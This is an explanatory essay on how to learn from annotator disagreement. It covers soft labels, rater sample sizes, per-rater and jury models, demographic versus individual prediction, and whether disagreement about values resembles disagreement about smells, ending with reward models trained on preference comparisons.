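If a share p of the population would give an answer and n randomly chosen people are asked, the standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If five raters split about evenly, the standard error of a label's share is √(0.25/5) = 0.22. So if three of five raters say "garlic", the share in the population could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. If 60 of 100 raters say "garlic", the soft label is still 0.6, but it is much less uncertain. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) therefore argues that a label should also record how uncertain the shares are.

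Kohli measured the practical effect of this uncertainty by training models on labels from random samples of ChaosNLI's 100 raters. Using all 100 raters improved on majority labels, and the last two columns of the table give the percentage of that improvement achieved with each smaller number of raters.

| Raters per item | Standard error for an even split | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
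|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

Three raters per item are enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, because a model learns from many similar items and the errors in their observed shares, some too high and some too low, partly cancel. Finding the contested items takes more raters. If the population is evenly split on an item, three raters will all agree a quarter of the time, and five will all agree about 6 percent of the time.

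Some of the comments in the Arabic dataset on which all three raters agreed would therefore probably divide a larger group. For those comments, a less certain prediction may be closer to what people in general think, even though it is further from the three votes. The loss Bazaid and Zubiaga measured may be partly due to the small number of raters.

Too few raters may also explain why soft labels didn't help in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026). The study used Reddit comments that three to five people had labeled from a list of 28 emotions, which is too few votes to estimate each emotion's share well. Soft labels moved the predictions of three standard methods slightly further from the raters' shares and made almost no difference for a fourth.

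The standard error is also valid only if the raters are a random sample of the people the model is meant to describe. One person's habits can change the shares considerably in a small panel. In a panel of five, replacing the person who used "chemical" least in Keller and Vosshall's study with the person who used it most would raise the word's average share by 0.14.

### Wavering or divided?

Adding raters makes a share more precise, but it can't show why people disagree. Suppose 50% of a large population says "garlic" applies to molecule A, and 50% says the same of molecule B. With A, each person says "garlic" on a random half of their sniffs. With B, half the people always smell garlic and the other half never do, perhaps because of a receptor variant. Ada, the invented rater from the first section, has smelled each molecule once and said "garlic" both times.

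| | Molecule A: everyone wavers | Molecule B: two firm groups |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label for "garlic" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a random person says "garlic" | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that Ada says "garlic" again | 50% | 100% |

A model trained on soft labels will predict 0.5 for Ada's next sniff of either molecule. No model could do better for A, but one earlier answer from Ada is enough to predict her next answer for B. Soft labels don't include individual answers. Having people smell each molecule a second time would distinguish the two cases, as it did for Ada and Ben. A record of each person's answers across many items would also help.

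Raters can also report their own doubt. Pavlovic and colleagues asked about six people per image to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. But converting these answers into a soft label can hide that doubt. If every rater accepts both 1 and 7, each rater's vote is split equally between them, and the average is 0.5 for each digit. If half the raters accept only 1 and the others only 7, the average is the same. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore calculated separate measures of how unsure the raters were.

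The Arabic raters' disagreement seems to have come more from lasting differences between raters than from individual inconsistency. Bazaid and Zubiaga showed them 96 comments again in a later session, and on average raters repeated their own label 93 percent of the time. Based on the vote counts, two different raters agreed on only about 77 percent of comments. As with the repeated smell ratings, inconsistency alone wouldn't produce such a gap, though some raters may have remembered their answers, and the repeated comments may have been easier than average.

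Some of this lasting disagreement may reflect different thresholds for calling something sexist. The three Moroccan raters each labeled between 33 and 55 percent of the comments sexist. A soft label of one third doesn't show whether a comment met only the lowest of the three thresholds or divided the raters for some other reason.

### How to score a predicted split

Accuracy against the majority label is the wrong test for a model that predicts the share of raters who give each answer. The table compares three predictions for a hypothetical comment that 55 percent of raters call sexist. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) defines Manhattan distance as the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of each answer, and the soft Brier score as the sum of the squares of these gaps. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

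| Predicted share for "sexist" | Matches the majority? | Manhattan distance | Soft Brier score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.55 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Accuracy scores the prediction of 0.99 as correct, although it is far from the raters' shares, and the much closer prediction of 0.45 as wrong.

Common tests of a model's confidence have the same weakness. A model is calibrated if, for example, its 70 percent predictions are correct 70 percent of the time, and "correct" usually means matching the majority. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this makes no sense when people really disagree. If 62 percent of people choose an answer, a model that gives it 0.62 looks underconfident, because the majority label is always that answer. In Kohli's experiment,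 using soft labels instead of majority labels raised the calibration error against the majority from 0.036 to 0.098, but lowered the error against the raters' shares from 0.090 to 0.031.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that scoring against shares also has a problem. When raters are close to evenly split on every item, an expert who must choose one answer can't do much better than someone who answers at random. A model that predicts shares can still score well, but so can one that always answers 50 percent without reading the item. A test set therefore needs both clear and contested items.

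The choice of distance also affects which prediction scores best. In the Arabic data, a model that can't tell unanimous from contested comments minimizes its average Manhattan distance by predicting the median share. Among comments with a sexist majority, the median is 1, so the model scores best when it is completely certain. Under the soft Brier score or the KL divergence, it scores best by predicting the average share, 0.86.

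Even a model that predicts the true shares will usually fall short of a perfect score when the test shares come from a few raters, because the observed shares vary by chance. For an evenly split item with five raters, a correct prediction of 0.5 has an average soft Brier score of 0.1. Testing on different raters from those who supplied the training labels better measures how well the model describes people in general. When Kohli trained models on 80 raters' answers and tested them on the other 20 raters, soft labels still did better, with an entropy correlation of 0.58 against 0.42 for the best label smoothing.

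None of these scores shows whether a model can predict Ada's next answer, because they all compare predictions with a group's shares.

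## How can a model represent who disagrees?

To predict Ada's next answer, we need a rater model, which predicts how a particular rater, or kind of rater, would answer. Rater models learn much more from a rater's earlier labels than from their age, gender, race or education, but a new rater has no earlier labels.

### A separate output for each rater

The simplest approach is to train a separate model on each rater's labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared this with a shared network that has a separate output for each rater. It used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 people labeled 27,665 social media posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post.

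In the shared design, the language model BERT turns a post into 768 numbers. Each rater has a small final layer that turns these numbers into probabilities for the two answers. If raters 3, 7 and 12 labeled a post, training compares only their three outputs with their labels, then adjusts their three layers and BERT, which all raters share. Every rater's output therefore benefits from what BERT learns from the other raters' labels.

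The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms. The models with rater outputs predict the majority label by taking a vote among all 18 outputs.

| Design | F1 for the majority label | F1 for individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | Not tested | 21 minutes |
| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 minutes |
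| Shared network, one output per rater | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 minutes |

The shared network predicted even the majority label better than the model trained on majority labels. Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent, because different raters may vote on two posts that contain the same phrase. But they didn't test how well the majority-label model predicts individual labels, so the results don't show how much the separate outputs learned about each person.

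The 18 outputs also differed more on posts that the raters disagreed about. A model trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, so predicting the amount alone doesn't require representing who disagrees.

A shared network with a separate output for each rater needs many labels per rater. Davani and colleagues tested one on a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, labeled by 82 raters, and it did better than the majority-label model for only two of six emotions. Some raters had given fewer than 100 labels, and some had no positive examples of an emotion to learn from. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the shared network did better for four emotions, though most differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

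### A vector for each rater

A model can also describe each rater with a short list of numbers, called a vector. Xu and Jurgens write the general form as

probabilities of the answers = softmax(φ(h, e))

Here h is the vector for the item, e is the vector for the rater, and φ is a learned function that combines them. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the rater vectors along with the rest of the model, so raters who answer alike tend to get similar vectors.

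Vectors work better than separate outputs when there are thousands of raters with few labels each. A separate final layer that turns BERT's 768 numbers into scores for two answers has 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 numbers to learn per rater, while a rater vector might have 32. To add a new rater, a developer can keep the rest of the model fixed and find the vector that best fits a few of that rater's labels.

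A model can instead use a vector for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. It can then make predictions for a person who has labeled nothing, but it will make the same predictions for everyone who belongs to the same groups.

| Design | What training needs | What it can do for a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Separate output per rater | Rater IDs and many labels from each rater | Nothing personal until it has a new output trained on their labels |
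| Rater vector | Rater IDs and some labels from each rater | Estimate a vector from a few labels |
| Group vector | Each rater's groups | Predict immediately, but identically for everyone in the same groups |
| Rater and group vectors together | Rater IDs, groups and some labels from each rater | Start from the groups, then adjust as labels arrive |

### Choosing whose votes count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) combines rater and group vectors and lets the user decide whose votes count. It uses 107,620 social media comments, and five people rated each one from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also reported their gender, race, education, politics and age, whether they were parents, and whether religion was important to them.

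The user describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 12 matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision.

The table shows the average error in predicting one person's rating of a new comment. The people in the test could also appear in the training data.

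| What the model knows about the rater | Average error, in points on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and identity | 0.61 |

Knowing the raters' groups reduced the error by 0.09, and adding their identities reduced it by another 0.20. Some of the 0.09 may also come from identity, since a combination of seven characteristics can identify one person.

Much of the gain from identity could also come from response style. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same dataset, in which adding a constant for each rater made predictions of individual ratings far more accurate. A constant corrects for someone who rates everything as toxic, but it doesn't help predict which comments that person will find unusually toxic. Scoring in the 2017 odor contest didn't reward this correction, so gains from personalizing text models aren't directly comparable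 with the contest's results.

Predictions for whole juries were more accurate. For 550 comments with ten raters each, the model's average error in predicting the mean rating was 0.27. If its errors for the ten raters were independent, we would expect about 0.61/√10 = 0.19. The model therefore seems to make some of the same mistakes about everyone, and a larger jury wouldn't remove those.

Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 juries they analyzed had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the decisions. But a sample of 5,002 of the dataset's raters included only 23 non-binary people, so the jury seats for non-binary people depend on very few people's labels.

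### Do groups or individuals predict labels?

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, 2023) tested whether group information helps a model that already has a separate output for each rater. They used that sample of 5,002 people, who rated about 22 comments each. They added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, between the shared network and the rater outputs. As a control, they assigned raters to groups at random. The table shows F1 scores for the comparison by gender.

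| Raters | Individual outputs only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, nor were those for age, education or sexual orientation. Scores for non-binary people varied by 6 to 7 points between runs, so the test could have missed a large effect for them. The group layers and the rater outputs were both linear, so a rater's output alone could in principle learn anything the two could express together. A group layer could therefore help only by letting the model use some members' labels to predict those of others in the group.

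The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Suppose 60 percent of women and 52 percent of men find a comment offensive. The best guess for any individual is "offensive", whether or not we know the person's gender. If there are as many men as women, this guess is right 56 percent of the time. Knowing someone's group can therefore fail to make guesses about individuals more accurate even when the groups really differ, although here it would slightly improve predicted probabilities.

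In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared describing raters by demographic group with identifying them as individuals. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual labels from the text alone or from the text plus a line about the rater. The line contained the rater's ID number, demographics (age, gender, race and education), or both.

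When models predicted how known raters would rate new texts, the raters' demographics improved the predictions a little and their ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. Models with IDs also came closer to the actual spread of ratings on texts that people disagreed about. For raters who weren't in the training data, neither kind of information helped noticeably. An ID can't help with someone new, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ.

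To find out why demographics helped with known raters, the researchers compared raters with a unique combination of characteristics to raters with a common one. Nearly all of the gain came from raters with unique combinations. The model had apparently learned to use a combination such as "Asian woman, 35 to 39, graduate degree" to identify an individual rater.

Groups may still matter. In the new-rater tests for four of the five tasks, the models trained on between 86 and 354 people, which isn't many for learning how combinations of four characteristics affect labels. Orlikowski and colleagues also point to a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which adding demographics to the text improved predictions and adding IDs made them worse.

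A rater's group may matter more when the text is about that group. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (November 2026), Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease trained a model with one vector for the rater's racial group and another for the group that a post targets. They tested how well it predicted the judgments of people from the targeted group, such as Black raters' judgments of posts about Black people.

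| What the model uses | Hate speech data, human-labeled targets | Hate speech data, detected targets | Toxicity data, detected targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors for the rater's group and the target | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| The rater's group, written into the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The target only | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The scores are macro-F1, and the toxicity data are those used for jury learning. The first row is for a version trained on one merged label per group for each post. Keeping every member's label raised the first score to 0.65, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

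These are large gains, but none of the models were given the individual raters' identities, so the study doesn't test whether a rater's group predicts labels better than the rater's individual identity. Gupta and colleagues present the lack of IDs as an advantage for privacy. The model can also make predictions for new people, though it must give the same answer for all Black raters. About three quarters of the hate speech labels came from White raters, so the model had far less data on the other groups.

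Demographics seem to predict labels weakly, except perhaps when the text is about the rater's own group. This resembles the result for smell, where culture-specific preferences account for only about 4 to 8 percent of the variance.

Raters can be grouped by agreement instead of demographics. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how often they agree and trains a model to predict each cluster's labels. This did better than using majority labels or modeling every rater separately. Clustering pools labels from people who have answered alike, which helps when each person has labeled only a few items. But raters can also agree because they use the same bad shortcut, and a new person must label some items before anyone can tell which cluster fits.

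### Asking a language model to imitate a group

A developer with no labels from a group might ask a language model to answer as a member of that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on five-point scales, with and without a description of the rater. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the group's actual ratings.

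The score depends on how far probability has to move along the scale to make the model's distribution match that of people's answers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two distributions are at opposite ends of the scale. For one Reddit comment, two of four women answered "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one answered "very offensive". Llama 70B, asked to answer as a woman, gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84 percent and scored 0.67.

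Without a description of the rater, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding one helped 10 of the 11 base models, which have learned only to predict text. For the 12 models further trained to follow instructions, the average effect was close to zero, but the effect differed between groups. Asking these models to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black raters on offensiveness by 0.074.

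The next table shows how much each group's average offensiveness rating differed from the average for all raters, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much naming the group changed the instruction-trained models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Change after naming the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
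| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the differences for Black and White raters by about half, and raised their ratings for women although women hardly differed from the average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the description brings out a stereotype of the group. But exaggeration explains only part of the poorer match with Black raters. The match worsened by 0.074, nearly as much as the ratings changed (0.080), which suggests that the models' ratings were already about as high as Black raters' or higher. If so, even a change of the right size would have made the match worse.

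Larger models matched people better overall, but adding a description didn't help them more than it helped smaller models. Each text had only about six human ratings, so a group's ratings of one text often came from one or two people. The researchers checked that the small number of ratings alone did not explain the main differences between groups.

### The 2025 shared task

Another option is to show a language model examples of a rater's own labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement in which one team used this approach. Predicting soft labels and predicting individual raters' labels were separate tasks. The competition dropped F1, which the previous one had used, in favor of measures such as Manhattan distance.

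A model that predicts every rater's labels correctly also gives the correct share of raters who chose each label, so its predictions can serve both tasks. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put labeled examples in a language model's prompt, had the model predict each rater's labels, and counted the predictions to estimate these shares, called soft labels. They report that the model predicted individual raters' labels effectively and that the resulting soft labels were competitive. They also trained a smaller model to predict the soft labels directly, an approach they consider promising. With prompting, a new person can be added without retraining, but the prompt must include some of that person's labels.

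### A sketch of a rater model for smell

The same ideas could apply to smell. The following model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It predicts how pleasant a person will find a molecule:

rating = panel average for the molecule + s + u × v

Here s is the person's response style, v describes the molecule and u describes the person's taste. If v and u are single numbers, v might be +1 for smoky molecules and −1 for flowery ones. Someone with a positive u then likes smoky smells more, and flowery smells less, than the panel does. A realistic model would use several numbers for each of v and u, and learn them from many people's ratings.

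A new person, Cara, smells four calibration odors.

| Odor | v | Panel average | Cara's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 40 | 62 | +22 |
| B | +1 | 55 | 69 | +14 |
| C | −1 | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| D | −1 | 35 | 25 | −10 |

The average difference is +6, which is the first estimate of s. For u, we reverse the signs for C and D and average again: (22 + 14 + 2 + 10)/4 = 12. Both estimates contain noise, so partial pooling moves them toward the average person's value of zero. Suppose s and u each have a variance of 100 across people and one rating has a noise variance of 400. Each estimate is an average over four ratings, so its noise variance is 400/4 = 100. The best weight for each estimate is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, which gives s = 3 and u = 6. For a new molecule with a panel average of 50, the model predicts 59 if it is smoky and 47 if it is flowery.

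The calibration odors have to differ. If all four were smoky, every difference would contain s + u, and we couldn't tell whether Cara likes smoky smells or just gives high ratings in general. A difference that comes from a single receptor would need its own calibration odor, such as androstenone.

Existing data give little reason to expect four odors to be enough. Even 100 ratings per person did not improve Higashi's model on the New York data, though it had only 55 people to learn from. The larger German dataset resembles the toxicity data, with many raters and few labels from each, but its 74 odorants are very few for learning which properties of a molecule make people disagree about its smell.

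A fair test would use people and molecules absent from the training data. It should compare the full model with a version that includes s but not u, because correcting for Cara's high ratings would reduce the error even if the model had learned nothing about which smells she likes.

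## Is disagreement about values like disagreement about smells?

Disagreement about values resembles disagreement about smells in that most of it is between people in the same country, and each person's own judgments are also partly inconsistent. But a smell rating describes what the rater perceives, whereas a value judgment can rest on a false belief and often concerns how to treat other people.

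### Values within and between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how important people find values such as conformity and autonomy, using three sets of surveys that covered 67, 19 and 62 countries and about 169,000 people. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and ruled out response style as an explanation.

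On average, country explains only 2 to 12 percent of the variation in people's values, according to Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. In more than 50 countries, people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, much as people in most places prefer vanillin to isovaleric acid.

Other estimates are higher. The World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016) reports an analysis of decades of surveys in which country explained 16 to 21 percent. The estimate also depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) analyzed World Values Survey responses from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country explained 9 percent of the variance in views on science and technology but 31 percent in views on sexuality.

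These figures are not directly comparable with culture's 6 percent share in the ranking of ten odorants. The total for that share includes the 41 percent due to the odorants themselves. Survey researchers usually calculate the share for one question at a time, so their total contains only differences between people. Calculated that way, culture's share of the odor rankings is 6/(6 + 54) = 10 percent, or about 7 percent after the correction for chance. For the ratings of 15 everyday smells, culture's share is (7 + 7)/(100 − 14) = 16 percent, counting both the groups' overall levels and their specific preferences.

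| What people judged | Share of the differences between people that lies between groups |
|---|---|
| Ten odorants (rankings, nine communities) | 10% |
| 15 everyday smells (ratings, five populations) | 16% |
| Importance of basic values | 2–12% |
| Science and technology | 9% |
| The economy | 13% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Sexuality | 31% |

Culture therefore seems to explain about as much of the disagreement about basic values as about smells, and more of the disagreement about religion and sexuality. The comparison is rough, because the smell studies used few smells and chose very different societies, and most of the surveys compared countries. Noise also lowers all these figures because it counts as variation within groups. If half of the variation within countries in views on sexuality were noise, country would explain 31/(31 + 34.5) = 47 percent of the remaining variation. The same correction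 would raise the figure for ranked odorants from 10 to 18 percent.

When group membership explains only a small share of the variance, the groups overlap a great deal. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) gives the example of trust in science, which is higher in Yemen than in the United States by about half a standard deviation, but the two countries' answers still overlap by 80 percent. For two groups of equal size, a gap of this size means that group membership explains only about 6 percent of the variance.

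People can also agree about a value and disagree about what it requires. Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries do, but they support gender equality less. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical examples differed between countries. But in a second study, participants could match examples from another country to the right value, so they seem to have understood the values in much the same way.

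Ratings of abstract values can miss disagreements that appear only in particular cases. This is almost the reverse of the problem with "musky", where people may differ only in vocabulary.

### Judgments of AI harm

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 Americans rate how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 specific requests. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather, to 100, for a request for help with trafficking children. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline requests.

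Features of the requests, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27 percent of the variance in the ratings. The full effect of the request is at least this large, because the features don't capture everything about it. The 27 percent is lower than the 41 percent for odorants, but this may be because borderline requests seem similarly harmful, while the ten odorants ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant.

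The raters' characteristics, including their politics, education and moral outlook, explained only 2 percent of the variance, or 7 percent when the model also included combinations of characteristics. Raters who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated raters gave lower ones. Li and colleagues conclude that raters' characteristics and their interactions with a request's content explain systematic disagreement. But the largest of these interactions had a standardized coefficient of 0.036, or about 0.1 percent of the variance.

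Most of the remaining variance comes from response style, personal views and noise. Each person rated each request only once, so the ratings can't separate personal views from noise, just as one sniff wasn't enough to separate them in the example of Ada and Ben.

Predictions of new ratings offer some evidence that the differences last. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model, predict each person's ratings of 50 requests. Its average error was 26 points without any examples, 25 points when it was given the panel's average ratings of the other 100 requests, and 20 points when it was given the person's own ratings of those 100. Pure noise couldn't produce that last improvement, but correcting for each person's response style might account for much of it.

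### Are value labels stable?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings of AI answers don't express a preference. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI models to give answers people rate highly. They draw on survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave at another time, which suggested that many had no stable opinion. Researchers call answers given without a stable opinion non-attitudes.

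Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the AI, as 10, 50 and 100. Of the 44 cases they examined in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classified 25 (57 percent) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, someone rated an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

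The 57 percent is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most ratings reflect no real preference. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' view of which content could support a preference. There is little to judge in a greeting, but a rater might still find it friendly one day and useless the next.

The researchers also compared each person's ratings of similar requests in the PluriHarms data. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36 percent of 673 comparisons, but more than half of these comparisons involved requests that the researchers thought deserved different ratings. For the three pairs of requests they considered equivalent, 29 percent of comparisons differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

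Ordinary noise could explain many of these differences. Suppose a rater has a fixed opinion, but each rating differs from it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √2 × 10 = 14 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 29 percent of pairs will differ by more than 15 points, which matches the data. But only 3 percent will differ by more than 30, so the large gaps need another explanation. One person rated two similar requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 and 0. That person may have had no real opinion, reacted to the wording or slipped with the slider.

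Smell ratings show that inconsistency alone doesn't prove a person has no preference. The New Yorkers' intensity ratings contained about as much noise as lasting personal difference, yet the people clearly smelled something. If people had no attitudes, the leftovers from two ratings, calculated as for Ada and Ben, wouldn't correlate at all. For the New Yorkers' pleasantness ratings, the leftovers correlated at 0.31. A similar test for AI feedback would need many repeated items per person.

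People's broad values are fairly stable. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* analyzed 11 years of surveys of 10,860 people, who each answered about three times on average. Differences between people made up 45 to 59 percent of the variance in each value, so people's answers in two surveys typically correlated at about 0.5. The German smell study found correlations of 0.51 to 0.74 for single odorants, but over only a week.

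The rest of the variance in the Dutch surveys combines noise with real changes of mind. Comparing short and long gaps between surveys could separate the two, since only real changes accumulate over time. In New York, smell ratings changed no more after a year than after 30 minutes, which suggests the changes were noise.

Removing inconsistent raters may itself introduce bias. In the PluriHarms data, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases raters toward leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may tend to keep harsh raters whether or not they are careful. The New York smell study had a similar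 problem, because its filter tended to remove people with a poor sense of smell. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves models trained on the data.

### Which lessons from smell carry over?

Smell researchers can give everyone the same molecule, but people who read the same request may imagine different situations. PluriHarms raters disagreed about a request for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. One rater may have pictured a nurse asking, and another a teenager in distress. Researchers can still repeat items to separate lasting differences from noise in such judgments, especially if each item specifies who is asking and why.

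The genetic check on smell ratings doesn't work for moral judgments. If someone has a weak OR7D4 receptor, that helps show that "faint" correctly describes how androstenone smells to them. If a gene made people judge others more harshly, it would explain their harshness but wouldn't show that their judgments were right.

A value judgment can also rest on a factual mistake. Suppose an AI assistant is asked what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, and two raters both want to prevent overdoses. One believes that answering prevents more overdoses than it causes, and the other believes the opposite. They can't both be right. Merging labels can help correct such mistakes, unless most raters make the same one. Developers could ask raters separately what they expect to happen and how bad they think it would be, and merge only the answers to the first question.

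Arguments can change people's value judgments, but they rarely change how people judge smells. A new name can make a smell seem nicer, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to find it nicer. Someone who revises a moral judgment after hearing a good objection will look unreliable on a retest, while someone who has never considered the objection may look reliable. Retests are still useful if only some raters see opposing arguments before the second rating. Any extra change among those raters comes from the arguments, although it could reflect social pressure as well as better reasoning.

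Some raters may report their values strategically, and the smell studies offer little help with this problem. A smell panelist usually gains nothing by exaggerating how much a vial smells of garlic, but a rater who wants an AI to refuse more requests has a reason to exaggerate harm. Suppose nine raters give a request an average harm rating of 40 and a tenth thinks it deserves 60. An honest answer makes the average 42, but an answer of 100 makes it 46. Asking again wouldn't expose the exaggeration, because the rater has the same reason to exaggerate every time.

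A person who dislikes a perfume can choose another one, but many value judgments concern what happens to somebody else. If one user thinks an AI should reveal a stranger's address and another thinks it shouldn't, giving each user their preferred answer doesn't protect the stranger. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system. A rater model can still predict who disagrees and by how much, but those predictions don't determine whose opinion should decide. The same problem arises with smells that affect other people, such as factory fumes that reach the neighbors.

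### Does lasting moral disagreement mean that several answers are right?

If one person calls a molecule "sweaty" and another calls it "floral", both can be right about their own experience. But someone who says torture is wrong usually means more than "I dislike torture", and so seems to contradict someone who says it is acceptable.

Philosophers disagree about what lasting disagreement about values shows. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that people's moral codes reflect their ways of life, and that this explains moral disagreement better than the idea that most people perceive objective values badly. Mackie concluded that there are no objective values, and that ordinary moral claims are all mistaken because they assume such values exist. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong argues that several answers can be right, because morality has to help people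 cooperate, and human nature rules out many moral codes but leaves more than one that works.

Other philosophers think lasting disagreement is compatible with a single right answer. David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), argued that many moral disputes depend on disputes about nonmoral facts or on poor reasoning. Long disputes in history and science don't make several incompatible theories true either. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that nearly everyone would reach similar moral beliefs under ideal conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts, understanding the arguments and being free of distorting influences.

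Existing evidence can't test this directly, because nobody lives under those conditions. *Worldwide divergence of values* found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which seems to be rising in some and falling in others. Parfit could reply that information and arguments have not reached everyone equally.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), point to experiments in which differences in factual beliefs seem less likely to explain the disagreement. In one, researchers sent American employers letters from a fictional job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over an insult to his honor. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant had instead stolen a car, responses didn't differ by region, so Southern and Western employers weren't simply more forgiving of crime. The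 employers may still have had different beliefs about how dangerous the applicant was, and a regional difference doesn't show that both attitudes are right.

Both views give someone collecting labels a reason to keep minority answers. If several answers can be right, merging the labels may discard some of them. Even if only one is right, the majority may have missed it, and keeping only the majority's answer would make that mistake harder to find.

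## How should a model learn from conflicting value judgments?

Developers train many AI assistants on raters' judgments of which of two answers is better. Pooling these judgments into one score per answer works well if raters differ only by chance. If they differ in what they value, the score doesn't show how strongly they feel or who disagrees. Other methods keep some of this information, but they need more data from each person, and someone still has to decide whose preferences count.

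### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers then use the scores to train the assistant. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

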